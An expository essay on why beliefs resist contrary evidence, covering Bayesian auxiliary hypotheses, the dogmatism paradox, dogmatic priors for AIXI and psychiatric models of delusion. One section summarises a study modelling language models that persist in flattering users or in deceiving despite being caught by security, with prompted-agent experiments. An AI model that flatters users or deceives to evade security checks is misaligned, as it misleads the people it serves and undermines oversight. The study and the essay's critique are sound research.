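Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how a Bayesian divides the blame, using a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *h* be the central hypothesis and *a* the auxiliary, and suppose that an observation rules out their both being true but has no other bearing on them. Then:

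P(*h* | not both) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − P(*h* and *a*))

Suppose *h* has a credence of 0.9, *a* has a credence of 0.6, and the two are independent. The credence that both are true is then 0.54, and the credence that at least one is false is 0.46.

| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| *h* and *a* both true | 0.54 | 0 |
| *h* true, *a* false | 0.36 | 0.36/0.46 = 0.78 |
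| *h* false, *a* true | 0.06 | 0.06/0.46 = 0.13 |
| both false | 0.04 | 0.04/0.46 = 0.09 |

The central hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.13. The observation multiplies the odds on *h* by 1 − P(*a* | *h*), here 0.4, so the log-odds on *h* fall further the more the learner trusted the auxiliary. Had the credence in *a* been 0.99 instead of 0.6, *h* would have dropped to 0.08 and *a* would have fallen only to 0.91. Astronomers in 1845 had much evidence for Newton's theory and little reason to think they had already found every planet, so they were right to blame the auxiliary.

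Each time a learner rescues a theory in this way, its credence in the theory should fall. If three separate anomalies each require the learner to give up a different auxiliary of the same strength, the odds on *h* are multiplied by 0.4 three times, and its credence falls from 0.9 to 0.37. A learner who explains away all three anomalies and stays at 0.9 is not following the formula. Gershman notes that conspiracy theories often need a growing chain of such auxiliaries, each supporting the one before.

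The calculation also assumes that *h* predicts the observation with near certainty once *a* is rejected. Gershman shows that this holds if the prior over auxiliaries is *sparse*, so that only a few have much probability, and the auxiliaries are *deterministic*, so that each predicts the observation either almost surely or hardly at all. The observation then eliminates the auxiliaries that do not fit it. The remaining ones were already candidates before the observation, though they may look like excuses invented afterward.

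If these conditions fail, the central hypothesis loses much of its protection. In the example above, the probability of *h* would fall from 0.9 to 0.42 if *h* without *a* gave the observation a probability of only 0.2 while the rivals of *h* still predicted it with certainty. The observation can be this improbable under *h* without *a* because the auxiliaries predict only loosely, or because the prior spreads its probability over many auxiliaries that fit the observation badly.

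Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the Newtonian prediction, and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it. But Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. By the formula, blaming the auxiliary was at first as reasonable for Mercury as it had been for Uranus, perhaps more so after the success with Neptune. The cases differed because later independent evidence confirmed Neptune but not Vulcan.

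Auxiliary beliefs about where evidence comes from can also justify treating good and bad news differently. In an experiment Gershman describes, participants looked for gold by choosing between two mines. Some knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Rocks are weaker evidence of a poor mine when a bandit may have put them there. Participants learned less from bad outcomes in the bandit condition than in the tycoon condition, although they also tended to learn more from good news overall.

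The same reasoning may explain why people sometimes disagree more after reading the same studies. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not, and both groups became surer of their original view. A reader who suspects researchers of bias can take an unwelcome study as further evidence of bias. Gershman argues only that a rational person could respond this way. Wishful thinking would explain many of the same results, so it is still unclear whether people actually reason like this.

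### If I know it, may I ignore the evidence?

An auxiliary hypothesis explains away contrary evidence after it arrives. The *dogmatism paradox* seems to show that we may dismiss such evidence in advance. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. The argument goes like this:

1. I know that *p* is true.
2. If *p* is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it points away from the truth.
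3. So I know that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I may disregard any future evidence against *p*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a car. I know that my car is in the car park. A reliable colleague, Doug, then tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed away. By the argument above, I may conclude that Doug's report is misleading, and I may say the same when the towing company rings. This reasoning is clearly faulty, and since people who only think they know something would reason the same way, the argument would protect any delusion.

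Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I know now that any report that my car was towed would be misleading, but once Doug tells me it was, I may no longer know where my car is, so I can't dismiss his report. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* gives this answer a Bayesian form. Suppose knowledge requires a credence of at least 0.95, and my credence in *p* is 0.96. Those credences correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 24 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 against *p* is enough to end my knowledge.

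Kripke objected that Harman's answer applies only once I have met the evidence. While I still know that *p*, I could make sure that I never meet it, for example by avoiding Doug. Harman's answer also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. If I know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads may leave that knowledge intact, yet ignoring the run completely still seems dogmatic.

A second answer is *fallibilism*, the view that we can know things without being certain of them. If my credence in *p* is 0.96, I should lower it in response to weak evidence against *p*, even if I still count as knowing *p*. Fallibilism can also explain why I should not avoid Doug. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, provided that gathering it takes no money, time or effort and that one uses it properly.

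Suppose I need to get to the airport. Relying on my car is worth 10 if it is there and −100 if it has been towed, while booking a taxi is worth 0. My credence that the car is there is 0.96, and Doug reports a tow in 90% of cases where there was one and 5% of cases where there was not. If I avoid Doug, I should rely on the car, for an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6. If I listen, I take a taxi when Doug reports a tow and otherwise rely on the car, for an expected value of 0.912 × 10 − 0.004 × 100 = 8.72. Listening is better even though most of Doug's tow reports would be false (4.8% of all cases, against 3.6% in which they would be true). I also don't expect listening to lower my credence on average, because a Bayesian's credence must equal the average of its possible later values (the martingale property).

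Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, but real enquiries take time and money. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) raises a different objection. If I know that Doug's report would be misleading, it is unclear why I should act on the small probability that it would not be. Fallibilists must say either that knowledge matters little for decisions, or that I stop knowing where my car is as soon as a decision depends on it. Salow thinks we need not accept either.

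Beddor instead asks what one can rationally *intend*. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot rationally form the intention. Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend what you know will be irrational when the time comes. So if ignoring Doug's report would be irrational once I have heard it, I cannot rationally plan beforehand to ignore it.

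This deals well with plans to ignore evidence, but less directly with plans to avoid it, because someone who successfully avoids evidence has none to ignore. One would first have to show that avoiding the evidence is irrational, which Good's theorem could do only when the evidence is free.

Borges (2015) argues that Kripke's reasoning fails even if knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error, so rejecting the paradox need not depend on fallibilism. Salow's solution does not rely on fallibilism either. It uses *Preservation*, the AGM principle that you may keep all your beliefs after a discovery that is consistent with them. Suppose you believe that Arsenal won because you read it in *The Times*, but you would give up the belief if *The Guardian* reported a defeat. If you also believe that *The Guardian* is reliable, you should believe that it will report a win, so you have no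 reason to avoid reading it. On this account, a dogmatist who avoids the newspaper does not trust their own belief enough.

Preservation may have exceptions. Suppose you lift a suitcase and judge that it weighs between 12 and 18 kilograms. You then learn that it weighs more than 17.5, which is consistent with your judgement, but now you should doubt that it weighs less than 18. Beforehand, you might reason that checking whether it weighs more than 17.5 could only make you lose a true belief. Salow replies that you should compare checking with not checking on the assumption that checking makes a difference. It does so only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kilograms, and on that assumption you no longer believe that it weighs less than 18.

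Salow's solution removes the argument for avoiding evidence but doesn't always give a reason to seek it. When the evidence would leave you unsure rather than change your mind completely, Salow also needs a theory of how to decide under uncertainty. The fallibilist answer, which is simpler for an agent that already has credences, is that contrary evidence should lower a belief's log-odds by the usual amount, whether or not the belief counts as knowledge.

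Scientists face this problem in practice when they discard data. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using charged droplets, and left out many that gave results far from the plausible range. The historian Gerald Holton was shocked to find in 1978 how much Millikan had not reported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains how the omissions could be defended. If most of the evidence fits together well, it can expose the rest as faulty, so discarding the outlying droplets was not necessarily dogmatic. But treating the remaining data as independent support for the value used to select them would count the same evidence twice.

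### A prior of zero

The formula for log-odds works only for credences strictly between 0 and 1. If a learner gives a claim a prior of 0, its odds are 0, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 0. The claim's negation then has a credence of 1, and no evidence can lower it.

Unlike a prior of zero, a very small prior can be overcome by enough evidence. Someone who gives a claim a credence of one in a million needs only about twenty independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to reach even odds. After one or two reports, however, this learner looks almost exactly like one with a prior of zero.

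In some versions of probability theory, conditional probabilities are basic instead of being calculated from unconditional ones. Salow notes that in these versions, evidence with a prior credence of 0 can lower a credence of 1. The learner must then already have rules for what to believe after an event it considered impossible. These rules are much like the plausibility orderings in logical models.

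### Priors that stop the learner from looking

A learner can also get stuck without giving any possibility a prior of zero. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how this can happen to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Roughly speaking, AIXI gives a positive prior to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

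When such a learner only has to predict a computable sequence, a poor prior adds at most a constant number of errors. But AIXI also has to act, and it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though not necessarily those of the actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter use this gap to build a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any computable policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and any ordinary AIXI prior, whose weighted mixture of environments they call ξ. They then add a "hell" environment that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π in this environment, its reward is 0 forever after.

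The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if departing from π would bring the maximum reward in ξ, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. This proves the theorem that π's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and expects more than ε from continuing.

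With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Nothing it observes while obeying can change this, because hell and ξ predict the same observations. Every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds 0 to the log-odds. The agent makes no mistake in updating, yet π can be any computable policy, including a terrible one. A person who thinks that a certain mushroom is deadly, and so never eats it, is in a similar position if nobody else eats it either. (In a *trapped prior*, by contrast, the evidence does arrive but a strong expectation distorts it.)

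Good's theorem gives this agent no reason to seek the evidence, because the agent expects that gathering it would sharply reduce its reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to sets of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but penalizes any departure, and it weights the twin much more heavily than the original.

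Leike and Hutter mention two remedies: making the agent explore more than its expected rewards justify, and making it more optimistic about untried actions. Either could correct a false belief that an action is disastrous, but some actions really are disastrous, and an agent that tries everything will eventually take one.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner can divide its credence only among the hypotheses it considers. If none of them is true, its model is *misspecified*, and more data will lead it to the least bad of its false hypotheses. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain why language models might keep flattering or deceiving people. Their framework comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo.

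An agent has a set of possible models of the world, each of which gives the probabilities of every action's consequences. Xu and colleagues measure how badly a model fits by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model. Over time, the agent favours the models with the smallest divergence on the data that its own actions produce, and chooses the action that is best according to those models. An action is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it produces data that lead the agent to choose it again. A wider class, the *rationalizable* actions, also includes actions that persist as part of a cycle.

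Their model of flattery shows how an agent's assumptions can shape its evidence. The agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and it wrongly assumes that the chances of approval for the two actions add up to 100%. Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that correction would get only 40%, and continues to agree. An agent that always corrects sees 90% approval and continues to correct. Both agents are wrong about the action they haven't tried, but neither collects the data that would show this. Correction is the only possible long-run outcome when users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

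The model of deception restricts the agent in a different way, by letting it consider only a limited range of values for the risk that security will catch it. Honesty brings a guaranteed reward, while deception brings a larger reward if it succeeds and a penalty if it fails. Under Xu and colleagues' Lemma 5.1, an agent that never deceives gets no information about the risk, so every belief in the range remains possible. If the agent does deceive, its belief settles on the value in the range closest to the true risk.

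In their experiment, honesty earned 10 points, successful deception 100 and failed deception −100. Deception is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. An agent that cannot believe in a risk above 0.1 will expect at least 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points from deceiving. If the true risk is 0.9, it will average −80, and no number of failures will make it stop. Their Theorem 5.2 covers every true risk above the threshold. The agent ends up always deceiving if all the risks it can believe in are below the threshold, and always honest if they are all above it. If they include values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception remains rationalizable because an honest agent never learns that its more optimistic beliefs are false.

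Xu and colleagues tested this on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They varied the true risk from 0 to 1 and ran each model for 50 rounds, showing the model its last ten results. They used three prompts to give the agents fixed beliefs.

| Agent | What its prompt specified | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | a "Red Team hacker", "structurally OPTIMISTIC", who puts the risk below 10% | deceived almost every time, even when it always failed |
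| Conflicted | an "uncertain decision-maker" who uses the observed frequency, but keeps the estimate between 10% and 60% | deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely |
| Pessimistic | a "cautious Security Researcher", "structurally PESSIMISTIC", who puts the risk above 90% | almost never deceived, even when there was no risk |

The results match the theorem, but they are weak evidence that it explains how language models normally behave. The overconfident prompt also told the model that it would "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that kept deceiving may simply have been following instructions. The experiment does not show that training gives models a hypothesis space that leaves out the truth.

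The experiment on flattery is more informative, because its prompt did not impose a belief. The prompt told the models to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the history for what earned rewards. They reliably corrected users only at the combinations of approval rates that the theory predicts. When approval was common for both actions, results varied widely between runs, and when it was rare for both, the models kept switching between them. However, a model that simply repeated an action after a reward and switched after a failure would show a similar pattern, so the results do not establish that the models held the particular mistaken belief that the theory describes.

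Xu and colleagues propose making AI systems safer by designing them so that they cannot form beliefs that would justify deception. Their pessimistic agent is an example, and it shows how resistance to revision can be useful without being warranted by evidence. The agent may well be safer, but its belief is no better justified than the overconfident agent's, because if the true risk is zero, it too will hold on to a false belief whatever happens.

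### One reaction, many possible priors

By the standard of probability theory, then, a learner's resistance is justified if its belief moves as much as the evidence requires, given its prior, its hypotheses and its beliefs about where the evidence came from. But an outsider usually sees only the learner's reaction. Gershman argues that Bayesian models are still testable, because anyone who can measure or impose the prior and the likelihoods can calculate the one correct posterior. To test the theory of auxiliary hypotheses, one would also need to establish which hypotheses the person was considering, and nobody had done this systematically when Gershman wrote.

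A Bayesian who hears a statement such as "the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60% and 70%" needs to know how likely that statement would be in each possible state of the world. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Inertial Updating with General Information* that if these probabilities are left open, essentially any way of changing one's beliefs is consistent with Bayes' theorem, so almost any reaction can be made to look rational.

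Two agents in the deception game might both continue to deceive after security has caught each of them ten times in a row. The first cannot believe in a risk above 10%. The second assumes that the risk is constant and estimates it from experience. Before these ten failures, it had failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, so its estimate has risen from 5% to 5.9%, as it should. The second agent would give up after 728 failures in a row, but the first never would. Until then, an observer who knows neither the second agent's record nor the first agent's limit cannot tell which of them is responding to evidence.

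## Models of unfounded beliefs that do not shift

The agent could not believe in a risk above 10% because of its prompt. Patients who believe in an impostor have no such prompt, so psychiatrists and philosophers have had to look for mechanisms that could both produce an unfounded belief and maintain it. One mechanism cannot easily do both, because a mind that adopts a strange idea on thin evidence would presumably drop it just as easily.

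### Capgras delusion and the two-factor theory

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their partner. The best-known explanation draws on prosopagnosia, a condition in which patients cannot consciously tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. Their skin still conducts electricity better when they see a familiar face, which is a sign of emotional arousal, so recognition seems to have both a conscious route and an emotional one. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* credits Ellis and colleagues with predicting, and later confirming, the opposite pattern in Capgras patients, who know the face but lack the emotional response. An impostor would explain why the person looks exactly like their spouse but feels like a stranger.

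The odd experience is probably not enough to cause the Capgras delusion. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) gives the main argument. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, also lack the stronger bodily response to familiar faces, but they do not come to believe in impostors. Two-factor theorists conclude that Capgras patients must have a second fault, in how they evaluate the idea once it occurs to them. This conclusion depends on assuming that because the two groups' bodies respond in the same way, they also feel the same thing, which nobody can check directly.

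Theorists disagree about what the second fault is. Suppose the odds that the spouse is an impostor are 1 to 1,000,000 beforehand, and the missing feeling is 1,000 times more probable with an impostor than with the real spouse. By Bayes' theorem the odds are now 1 to 1,000, so the patient should look for another explanation. Ryan McKay thinks patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains the experience and too little to how improbable it was beforehand. A patient who ignored the prior odds altogether would put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of an impostor.

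Max Coltheart and colleagues think instead that the patient's first inference is rational, which would require the missing feeling to favour the impostor explanation by more than a million to one. On their account, the fault is that the patient fails to revise the belief later. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* reports McKay's objection that it is hard to see why someone could take in the strange experience but not the contrary evidence that follows it. But McKay's own account has trouble explaining why the delusion persists, since a patient who neglects priors should be easily persuaded by the next good explanation, for instance that the "impostor" remembers the honeymoon because they were there.

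The delusion may persist partly because evidence for it keeps arriving. As Flores (2021) points out in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, the brain damage does not go away, so the patient has the same unsettling experience at every meeting. These experiences all come from one fault and should count as one piece of evidence, like the ten copies of a single report. A patient who counted each experience as new evidence would reach even odds on the delusion at the second meeting and odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour at the third. This cannot be the full explanation, because people with prefrontal damage presumably have the experience repeatedly too, yet they do not develop the delusion.

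Evidence from brain lesions fits a two-factor account but does not settle what the second factor is. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, which followed one patient with a degenerative disease, found that right frontal areas were relevant to the delusion. It also describes a study of stroke patients with Capgras and similar delusions, whose lesions were connected to a region active when things seem familiar and to a right frontal region active when expectations are violated.

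### Misjudging how reliable the evidence is

Predictive-processing theories try to explain delusions with a single kind of fault. On these theories the brain constantly predicts its own input, at levels that run from simple features up to abstract beliefs. When a prediction fails, the mismatch (the *prediction error*) travels upwards and revises the level above. How much it revises depends on *precision*, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal is. In the simplest case, where uncertainty follows a bell curve and precision is 1 divided by the variance, the rule is:

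new estimate = old estimate + [precision of evidence / (precision of evidence + precision of prior)] × (observation − old estimate)

The precision of the new estimate is the sum of the two precisions.

Suppose someone expects a neighbour's hostility to be 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a precision of 9. The neighbour then stares for a moment, which looks like a hostility of 7, but a stare is poor evidence and deserves a precision of only 1. The table compares someone who gives the stare a precision of 1 with someone who gives it 81. Both then have friendly meetings with the neighbour, and they correctly treat each meeting as an observation of 1 with a precision of 1.

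| | Stare weighted correctly | Stare given a precision of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stare | 1 (precision 9) | 1 (precision 9) |
| After the stare | 1.6 (precision 10) | 6.4 (precision 90) |
| After one friendly meeting | 1.55 (precision 11) | 6.34 (precision 91) |
| After 90 friendly meetings | 1.06 (precision 100) | 3.7 (precision 180) |

The second person gave one moment too much weight, which both created the suspicion and made it hard to revise. This person handles every later meeting correctly, yet the suspicion hardly changes. An observer who saw only the later meetings could not tell this person from someone who had earned a precision of 90 through ninety careful observations.

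The belief no longer resists revision if the brain keeps giving too much weight to surprising evidence. A friendly meeting with a precision of 81 would lower the estimate from 6.4 to 3.8 in one step. Overweighted prediction errors alone therefore suggest that a person's beliefs would change abruptly, so theorists usually add a second effect. In Tappin and Gadsby's summary (*Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, 2019), overly precise errors, which the person should have disregarded, cause a new belief to form, and an overly precise belief then shapes how the person sees later evidence.

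Some direct evidence supports the first effect. In an experiment that Bortolotti and Miyazono describe, people learned which foods led to allergic reactions while a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex. In healthy people, this region was much more active when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. The difference was smaller in people with delusions and schizophrenia, as if expected outcomes surprised them too. This fits how such delusions often begin, with trivial events suddenly seeming important. For example, someone might notice the colours of the doors along a street and conclude that the pattern carries a message.

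Williams (2018), in *Hierarchical Bayesian models of delusion*, raised two challenges to this approach. First, the models put perception and belief in one hierarchy, and Williams argues that the usual descriptions of that hierarchy cannot accommodate everything delusions are about. If higher levels represent larger or longer-lasting things, for example, a belief about a microchip in a tooth has no obvious place. Second, Williams argues that healthy people do not form beliefs in a Bayesian way, so it makes little sense to explain delusions as a disturbance of Bayesian inference. Corlett (2018), in *A Reply to Dan Williams on Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Delusions*, called the critique "lucid and compelling" while setting out to answer it.

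Tappin and Gadsby reply to the second challenge. Williams cites confirmation bias, but the classic studies mostly measure how convincing people find new information, and a Bayesian should also find information less convincing when it conflicts with much other evidence. In an example they borrow, a supervisor has heard from a dozen colleagues that an employee does poor work. When a thirteenth praises the employee, the supervisor can reasonably suspect that this colleague is a poor judge. In studies of motivated reasoning, researchers can randomly assign people to read that gun control works or that it doesn't, but they usually don't assign the motives. Supporters and opponents differ in both their prior beliefs and what they would like to be true, and either difference could explain their reactions.

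This protects the models from refutation but gives no reason to accept them. Tappin and Gadsby make the same point, saying that most of this evidence is consistent with both Bayesian and non-Bayesian minds.

### Evidence that comes round again

In Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève's *circular inference* model, a message in a network of beliefs returns to where it started and gets counted again. Most long-range connections in the brain excite the cells they reach, so a signal that travels up the hierarchy can trigger another that comes back down. Inhibition normally cancels any signal that only repeats the original message. If inhibition is too weak, the brain treats the repeated message as independent information. In an *ascending loop*, it mistakes returning sensory evidence for prior knowledge, so we "expect what we see". In a *descending loop*, it mistakes a returning prior for sensory evidence,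 so we "see what we expect".

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested the idea on 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people of similar age, gender and education. In each of 240 trials, participants first saw two baskets whose sizes indicated how much a fisher preferred each of two lakes. The baskets then disappeared, and participants saw the lakes, each with 50 red or black fish in varying proportions. The fisher had caught a red fish, and participants marked on a scale how sure they were that it came from the left or the right lake. The experimenters could calculate the right answer because the baskets supplied the prior and the fish the evidence.

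The study compared three models of the participants' responses. "Simple Bayes" adds the log-odds from the baskets to the log-odds from the fish. "Weighted Bayes" lets a participant trust either source less than fully. The circular model also lets each source count more than once. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, simple Bayes scored 8,464, weighted Bayes 5,293 and the circular model 1,220.

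The patients' responses to weak evidence revealed the circularity. Under both Bayesian models, the log-odds of a participant's answer can never change by more than the log-odds of the evidence. The slope relating the two should be 1 for a participant who trusts the fish completely and lower for one who trusts them less. The patients' slopes were well above 1 when the evidence was weak. For example, if 60% of the red fish are in one lake, the odds that a red fish came from that lake are 1.5 to 1. Someone who counts this evidence five times arrives at odds of 7.6 to 1 and is 88% sure.

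The patients had much stronger ascending loops than the healthy group, but their descending loops were about the same. Among patients, stronger ascending loops correlated with more severe delusions (0.61) and hallucinations (0.47), while the strength of descending loops correlated with symptoms such as emotional withdrawal. These figures are uncertain because the study tested many correlations on 25 patients. Poor memory correlated with giving the vanished baskets less weight and could explain it, but memory did not correlate with the strength of the loops.

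Later findings are mixed. *Taking others into account* (2021) notes that studies of faulty inference in schizophrenia disagree about where the fault lies and have mostly failed to link it convincingly to symptoms. The healthy group in the fish experiment also showed some circularity, and *Circular inference in bistable perception* uses this to suggest that circularity might help explain why an ambiguous figure seems to flip between two interpretations. Circular inference is not a feature of every psychiatric or developmental condition (*No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*). *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* models a delusion shared by two people, in which the reverberation runs between them rather than within one person.

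Ascending loops explain overconfidence better than they explain why beliefs persist. Someone who counts all new evidence five times will also count contrary evidence five times, so they should change their mind faster than other people. A belief will last only if the repeated counting favours what the person already thinks, as it would in a descending loop.

### Trapped priors

The idea of a *trapped prior*, which dates from 2021, concerns that case. When someone with a phobia of dogs is alone in a room with a Rottweiler that sits calmly and wags its tail, their experience combines what the dog does with what they expect of dogs. If the expectation is strong enough, the experience is terrifying, and they remember the dog as one more terrifying dog. Therapists who once tried to cure phobias through this kind of immersion could leave patients more afraid.

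An exact Bayesian cannot get trapped in this way. Suppose the person's odds are 99 to 1 that the dog is dangerous, and calm tail-wagging is four times as probable from a safe dog as from a dangerous one. Seeing it lowers the odds to about 25 to 1. No prior can turn evidence of safety into evidence of danger. If fear narrows attention and the person barely notices the tail, the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1 but not past it, so the weaker signal still cannot raise the odds of danger.

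The trap therefore requires an error in updating. One proposed error is that the brain treats its conclusion as new evidence. It combines expectation and observation into an impression with odds of 25 to 1, then multiplies those odds by the 99 to 1 it started with, which raises them to about 2,450 to 1. This counts the expectation twice, as in a descending loop.

This version of the mistake increases fear only above a threshold. If the odds on danger start at *O* to 1 and the observation should divide them by 4, the faulty result is *O* × *O*/4, which exceeds *O* only when *O* is above 4. A person who starts at 99 to 1 leaves the room more afraid, while one who starts at 3 to 1 drops to 2.25 to 1, a change in the right direction but too small. The threshold would explain why therapists now begin with pictures of dogs and work up slowly, and it implies that sufficiently strong evidence could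 still free anyone from the fear.

Other mechanisms could also explain why the fear persists. The brain might store a label in place of a probability. It would judge that the dog is 96% likely to be dangerous, act as if that were certain, and record the meeting as the hundredth dangerous dog out of 101. It might round very high credences up to 1, after which no evidence can lower them. Or it might never consider the hypothesis that dogs are safe, as long as "this one is waiting for its moment" fits well enough. More careful counting would help with the first problem, but someone with the last needs a new hypothesis. All three mechanisms have far less experimental support than circular inference, and even in that research the patients' delusions were associated with ascending loops.

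### Beliefs that protect the self

The mechanisms described so far are all faults in a system meant to track the truth. *Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) argues that some resistance comes instead from a "psychological immune system" that is working properly, but whose function is to defend a person's sense of self. Evidence against a belief that people identify with is painful, and they adjust their beliefs to relieve the pain. The more they identify with the belief, the stronger the reaction.

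Mandelbaum cites a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read an article that the *New York Times* had supposedly refused to print at the request of church leaders. It reported the discovery of letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who dismissed the article did not change their views. Those who accepted it as true became *more* convinced that Jesus was the Son of God. Mandelbaum argues that no choice of prior could make this response Bayesian, because these participants accepted the evidence and then strengthened the belief it contradicted.

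This conclusion rests on a small study. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, points out that only twelve believers accepted the article, all of them girls from one high-school youth programme in New Jersey, and that nobody has properly replicated the result. The wider evidence for such a *backfire effect* is also weak. Tappin and Gadsby report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested more than 10,000 people on 52 political topics, including abortion and gun violence, and did not find the effect on any of them. In a famous study, reading a correction made American conservatives surer that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, but a second experiment in the same study did not reproduce the result.

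Even the classic death-penalty experiment, in which mixed evidence seemed to push both sides further apart, now looks less secure. According to Haydar, the effect replicates when researchers ask people afterwards how their views have changed, but not when they measure those views before and after showing the evidence. People who report a shift may be signalling loyalty to their side. Small payments for correct answers also make partisans' factual claims more moderate.

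Simple persistence has better support than backfire. In experiments from the 1980s, participants formed a theory about whether risk-takers make better or worse firefighters, sometimes just by imagining that it was true, and largely kept it after seeing contrary data. The psychological immune system may not explain this, because Mandelbaum holds that only substantial threats activate it, and few people's sense of self depends on their beliefs about firefighters.

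Haydar instead proposes a Bayesian mind with limited resources. Nobody can consult all their evidence every time they think about a question, so the mind draws from a "sampling bucket" of evidence that seems relevant. Evidence that was useful before is more likely to be in the bucket. Someone can therefore sincerely accept a new finding but fail to draw on it when they next consider the belief it undermines. The updating is approximately Bayesian, and the bias arises earlier, when the mind selects evidence.

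This account plausibly explains why a belief persists. It explains a *rise* in confidence only if the mind draws the old evidence again and treats it as new, which is again double counting. Haydar also admits that psychologists know little about how such buckets form, so the account can fit many results after the fact. Calling the process Bayesian does not make the resistance justified. If a person has accepted a finding but the calculation leaves it out, the belief is firmer than the person's evidence warrants.

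### Whether delusions respond to evidence

Most of these models try to explain why delusions do not respond to evidence. Flores argues that they do, in the sense that people with delusions have the *capacity* to revise them rationally. Something can mask this capacity for months without destroying it, just as a runner who can cover ten kilometres in under forty minutes keeps that ability on a day when they are tired or injured. The masks Flores identifies are strange experiences that keep returning, the wish to keep the belief, and biases in reasoning.

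The clearest case for this view is a patient known as LU, who had Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead. When asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, LU said that her grandmother's eyes were closed and she did not move. LU agreed that this did not fit with the fact that she herself could move and talk, and she became less certain that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Bortolotti and Miyazono use what appears to be the same case to illustrate a delusion that resists evidence, because the patient still said she was dead after admitting that dead people do not usually move or talk. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the patient kept the belief during the conversation but seems to have lost it within a week. A single case cannot show that the conversation caused the recovery.

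Cognitive behavioural therapy provides broader evidence. Therapists encourage patients to test their beliefs against the facts, and reviews of trials find that the therapy reduces delusional conviction. Flores argues that a few sessions could hardly create a new mental capacity, so patients must have had it already. However, the effects are small to medium, and many patients do not benefit. A good relationship with the therapist is also part of the treatment, so some of the benefit may come from trust or calm rather than the evidence.

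Flores makes a subtler argument from the avoidance of evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang recalls that, during a period of Cotard delusion, she came to avoid evidence that she was alive. It would be odd to avoid evidence that could not affect one's beliefs. But as Flores concedes, this shows only that the evidence would have some effect. A patient might revise a belief slightly in the right direction and still be unable to revise it as much as the evidence warrants.

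The main experimental evidence against Flores is the *bias against disconfirming evidence*. Todd Woodward and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia revise strongly held beliefs on any subject less than other people do when they meet contrary evidence, and described this as a general impairment. Flores replies that the same people respond normally to supporting evidence, still revise their beliefs somewhat in response to contrary evidence, and in other tasks revise them too much. They also tend to accept explanations that most people would dismiss at once, which gives them more ways to account for contrary evidence. Flores suggests that their small revisions might therefore be rational, in which case the fault would lie in what they find plausible.

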